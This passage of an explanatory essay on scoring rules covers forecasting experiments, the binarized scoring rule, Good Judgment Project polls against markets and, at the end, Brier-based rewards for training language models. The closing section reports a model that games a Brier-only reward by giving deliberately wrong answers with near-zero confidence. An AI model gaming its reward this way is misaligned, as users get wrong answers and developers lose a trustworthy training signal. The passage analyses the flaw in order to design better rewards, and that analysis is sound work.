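The more money a risk-averse person has, the less an extra dollar is worth to them, so the last fraction is below 1 when $f$ is above 50%. The reported probability therefore moves towards 50%. The same forecaster would report 57.5% when they believe 60%, and 89.5% when they believe 95%.

The effect nearly disappears if the forecaster thinks of the payment as an addition to \$1,000 they already have, and the best report is then 79.6%. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, similarly argue that people who make repeated forecasts and care only about their final total should behave almost as if they were indifferent to risk, because good and bad luck average out. They add that people in other experiments did not always behave this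 way. In a tournament, a prize for finishing first can also push the same forecaster towards 0% or 100%.

Even someone indifferent to risk has little reason to be exact. Reporting 70% instead of 80% lowers the expected payment by only \$1, from \$84 to \$83. It lowers the actual payment by \$5 if the event happens and raises it by \$15 if it doesn't, so a slight dislike of bad results can outweigh the expected loss. Experiments usually pay far less than \$100. Under Sonnemans and Offerman's payment table, a ten-point misreport cost about half a US cent.

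### Working back from reports to beliefs

One remedy is to measure how each person distorts their reports and then correct for the distortion. Sonnemans and Offerman tested an early version on 21 people. Participants watched a series of 20 coin tosses and estimated the probability that the coin was a "false" coin that tended to repeat its previous result. They then chose between gambles with stated probabilities that offered the same pairs of payments as the scoring rule. Someone who picks the payments for a 70% report when the stated probability is 80% will presumably also report 70% when they believe 80%, so the researchers could translate each report into a belief.

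The correction made little difference. After the researchers excluded three people with inconsistent choices, the corrected probabilities differed from the reported ones by 3.6 percentage points on average, with no systematic pattern. But the experiment had 18 people and gambles spaced five points apart, so it could easily have missed a small bias.

Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A truth serum for non-bayesians*, extended the method to theories in which people distort probabilities themselves. Participants report on events with known probabilities, and the researcher plots a curve showing the report given for each true probability. The researcher then uses the curve to convert reports on events with unknown probabilities back into probabilities. Among 93 participants, 15.3% of reports on the known events were exactly 50%, although only 5% should have been.

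Ordinary risk aversion doesn't explain this excess, because the formula above gives a report above 50% for any belief above 50%. More likely, people who particularly dislike doing worse than they expected choose 50% because it pays the same whatever happens. The correction can't recover the beliefs of someone who reports 50% whenever their belief is between 40% and 60%. It also takes many extra questions per person, which would be a lot to ask of tournament volunteers.

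### Paying with a chance of a prize

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, changed the payment so that participants' attitudes to risk shouldn't affect their reports. The experimenter draws a random number, and the participant wins the larger of two fixed prizes if their error is below that number and the smaller prize otherwise. If the number is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and the error is the half-scale Brier score, someone who scores 0.04 has a 96% chance of the larger prize. Because only two payments are possible, both risk-averse and risk-seeking people should want the best chance of the larger one, and reporting honestly gives them that chance.

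Hossain and Okui found that reports were closer to the true probability under this rule than under the quadratic rule when the same people used both. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020), in *Replication*, confirmed the results in a near replication. Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2012), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities with Binary Lotteries*, found that paying people in chances of winning a prize made them behave as if they were indifferent to risk. However, Sonnemans and Offerman cite a 1999 study by Reinhard Selten and colleagues that suggests such payments don't work.

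### When people see the payoffs

A rule can outperform the quadratic rule and still distort reports. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) tested Hossain and Okui's rule by varying how much they told participants about it. Students in Pittsburgh saw a red urn and a blue urn on a screen, along with the chance that the computer would select the red one (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%). They then reported the chance that it had selected red, with an \$8 prize at stake, so an honest report simply repeated the number on the screen.

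All participants heard that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. Some also saw the chance of winning for each possible report, and some of those had a calculator that combined the chances for the two urns. Others got only a verbal description of how the lottery worked, or no details. Each version had 59 or 60 participants, who each made ten such reports. A "false report" is any number other than the one on the screen.

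| Information about the payoffs | False reports, all probabilities | False reports, probabilities other than 50% | Of these, moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chances of winning | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3 points |
| Exact chances and a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9 points |
| Verbal description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8 points |
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8 points |

People who knew exactly what they stood to gain were about twice as likely to misreport. Their false reports were off by 16.7 percentage points on average, which added at least 0.012 to their average half-scale Brier score. For probabilities other than 50%, Danz and colleagues attribute 38% of the false reports to the task itself, about 25% to people finding it hard to combine the two chances, and the remaining 37% to some other feature of the payoffs. Risk aversion probably isn't the cause, because the rule removes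 its effect in theory and people's attitudes to risk didn't predict their false reports.

Among the participants who explained their thinking, one had noticed that reporting 50% gives a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer selects, and mostly reported 50%. With a known probability of 80%, reporting 80% would have given an 84% chance of the prize.

The payoffs had the same effect without any mention of beliefs. Danz and colleagues had 162 people choose directly between the pairs of chances. When the red chance had a 20% probability of counting, 50.6% chose a pair closer to the middle than the one with the best overall chance of winning, and 19.8% chose a more extreme pair.

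Another 60 participants started with no details, but after each round they saw the chances of winning that their reports had earned. This version is the most like a tournament, where people see their scores after questions resolve. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two. In those last two rounds, for probabilities other than 50%, 27.5% of reports were too extreme and only 8.7% had moved towards 50%. These figures don't fit the interpretation of Danz and colleagues, who take the rise in false reports as further evidence of a bias towards the centre. One possible reason for the extreme reports is that the more likely urn was usually the right one, and each time it was, giving it a higher probability would have earned a better chance of winning.

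The ordinary quadratic rule did no better on this test. In an online experiment with 60 people in each group, false reports were more common among those who saw the payoffs (39.2%) than among those who didn't (25.6%).

The problem also appeared with real beliefs, not only in the artificial task of repeating a number from a screen. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study in which men were more confident than women of winning an arithmetic contest. When participants were not told the details of the payoffs, women rated their chance of coming first 15 percentage points lower, on average, than men who had done equally well. When they were told, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant, because the men's reports had moved towards the middle.

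The simplest lesson for a tournament organiser is to tell forecasters that honest reports give the best expected score, and to emphasise tables of possible scores less. Danz and colleagues are uncomfortable with hiding the incentives altogether, since incentives are supposed to be the reason people tell the truth. They suggest asking simpler questions with stronger incentives, such as whether a probability is above 30%. That would suit a reader with one decision to make, but it would discard much of the information a tournament collects.

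### Effort, experience and extreme reports

Sonnemans and Offerman also tested whether the quadratic rule makes people work harder. Participants estimated what share of a wheel of fortune was blue, and could watch up to 20 spins of each wheel before answering. The rule determined the pay of 23 people, while 33 others received a flat fee. Both groups watched many spins, and they didn't differ significantly overall in the number of spins they watched or the accuracy of their estimates.

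The small stakes help explain this result. If every share of blue is equally likely at the start, the expected half-scale penalty after $n$ spins is about $1/(6(n+2))$ above that of someone who knows the true share. Watching 20 spins instead of 10 therefore improves the expected score by 0.006, which was worth about a third of a US cent for half a minute of waiting. The experiment shows that people will make an effort without being paid for accuracy, but it provides little evidence about what a larger reward would do.

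Three of the 23 people under the quadratic rule reported 50% for long stretches. In the flat-fee group, one person always reported either 0% or 100%. Healy and Kagel's lecture slides responding to Danz and colleagues list two drawbacks of not paying for accuracy, more noise and more default answers such as 50%. The wheel experiment showed neither difference, perhaps because people enjoyed the task.

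People may also need practice to exploit a bad rule. In *Subjective Probabilities and Scoring Rules*, Nelson and Bessler (1989) used an improper rule to score people whose earlier choices showed no aversion to risk at these stakes. Over many rounds the participants behaved as the theory predicts, but inexperienced ones sometimes missed the best strategy at first. A flaw such as the extra weight on questions that close early could therefore distort veterans' behaviour more than newcomers'.

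Testing whether people respond differently to the quadratic (Brier) rule and the log rule requires having them answer under each. Bickel's comparison of exam results applied different rules to the same answers, so it can't show whether students would have answered differently. In theory, the log rule should discourage shading more at the extremes. The expected Brier penalty for misreporting a belief by ten points is the same whatever the belief, but under the log rule it is 0.081 for reporting 89% when you believe 99%, four times the 0.020 for reporting 60% when you believe 50%.

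### Polls against prediction markets

The test closest to a real tournament took place inside the Good Judgment Project. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports on more than 2,400 people who forecast 261 events over two seasons. The project randomly assigned them to prediction markets or to "prediction polls". In the markets, people traded with each other on whether events would happen, and the project ranked them by earnings. In the polls, people stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and the project ranked them by Brier score.

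Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But team polls beat the markets once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest at the start of long questions.

Part of the markets' lead over the simple average could come from stale forecasts. If three of ten people have moved to 80% after some news and the other seven are still at 50%, the average is 59%, while a few active traders can move a market price to 80%. Giving recent forecasts more weight addresses this without changing how the project scores anyone.

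Random assignment makes it unlikely that the two groups differed much in ability, so the experiment is good evidence about which system works better as a whole, but it can't isolate the effect of the Brier score. The market group had a different task, saw prices and competed for earnings. Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets* reports that the best poll forecasts came from teams of up to 15 people. Those forecasts then went through a statistical algorithm. The results also measure the crowd's accuracy, which can be good even if many individuals shade or exaggerate their forecasts.

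Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same participants trade on geopolitical events and state their probabilities, which removed differences between people. Combining the stated probabilities with the market prices was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone. Participants evidently knew things that the prices did not fully reflect, but this experiment too compares ways of collecting forecasts, not ways of scoring them.

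### Training language models with a Brier-based reward

Developers can also use the Brier score to train AI models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Training aims to raise the average reward, so it has no direct equivalent of risk aversion. The usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

That reward is poorly suited to training a model to give accurate probabilities. If "yes" is right for 70% of a set of similar questions, a model earns the most by always answering "yes", just as a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely minimises expected absolute error by reporting 100%. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) therefore predicts that models trained this way will be overconfident.

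It also describes a small change that fixes the problem when a model chooses from a list. If the model picks option $a$, to which it gave probability $p_a$, the reward is $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if not. Picking a correct option at 70% earns 0.3, and picking a wrong one at 20% earns −0.2. On average, training then changes the probabilities in proportion to

$$\sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac12\,\nabla \sum_a (p_a-c_a)^2 ,$$

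where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The sum on the right is the full-scale Brier score, so training on this reward lowers it.

Listing every possible answer is impractical for open questions. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model give one answer and a confidence $q$ that it is correct. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus the half-scale Brier score of the confidence. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the expected reward is

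$$p - \left[p(1-p) + (q-p)^2\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2 .$$

The best strategy is therefore to report confidence honestly and, because $p^2$ rises with $p$, to choose the answer most likely to be right.

The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier score alone, a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns a perfect 0, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns at best −0.24 on average. Adding the correctness term raises that average to 0.36 and leaves the deliberately wrong answer at 0.

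*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the Brier score is safer here than the log score because it is bounded. With a log penalty, deliberately wrong answers would earn more when the best available answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. But a bounded penalty can still be too heavy. With the full-scale Brier score, the best expected reward would be $2p^2 - p$, where $p$ is the chance that the answer is right, and this is negative for any $p$ between 0 and 50%. The two scales normally reward the same behaviour, but in this formula the full scale would teach a model to give deliberately wrong answers to hard questions.

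*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) compared several rewards on Qwen 2.5, a small model with 3 billion parameters, using a modified set of general-knowledge questions. The table shows results on one part of the test set. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins.

| Reward | Accuracy | Average confidence | Calibration error | Brier score (half scale) |
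|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 99.1% | 0.365 | 0.366 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 63.2% | 62.9% | 0.042 | 0.224 |
| A variant, "Brier-2" | 53.0% | 54.6% | 0.016 | 0.175 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0001 |

Training on correctness alone produced a model that was almost certain of every answer but wrong more than a third of the time. Damani and colleagues' reward removed nearly all of this overconfidence without reducing accuracy. The model trained on the Brier score alone scored well by answering every question wrongly and reporting almost no confidence in its answers.

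Brier-2 improved calibration but lost ten points of accuracy. On another, harder part of the test set, it was right 23% of the time, compared with 42.5% for the model trained on correctness alone. A reward that puts too much weight on calibration would have this effect.

Damani and colleagues' reward mostly improved the model's calibration, not its resolution. The model learned roughly how often it was right, but not much about which answers were right. Its Brier score was 0.224, barely better than the 0.233 that a model would get if it were right 63.2% of the time and always gave that figure as its confidence. The trained model gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one in about 64% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Larger models might be better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones.

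The loophole exists only because the model chooses the answer that its confidence refers to, much as forecasters can improve their average by choosing easy questions. Developers can safely train a model on the Brier score alone if it must give a probability for a fixed event, such as an election result.
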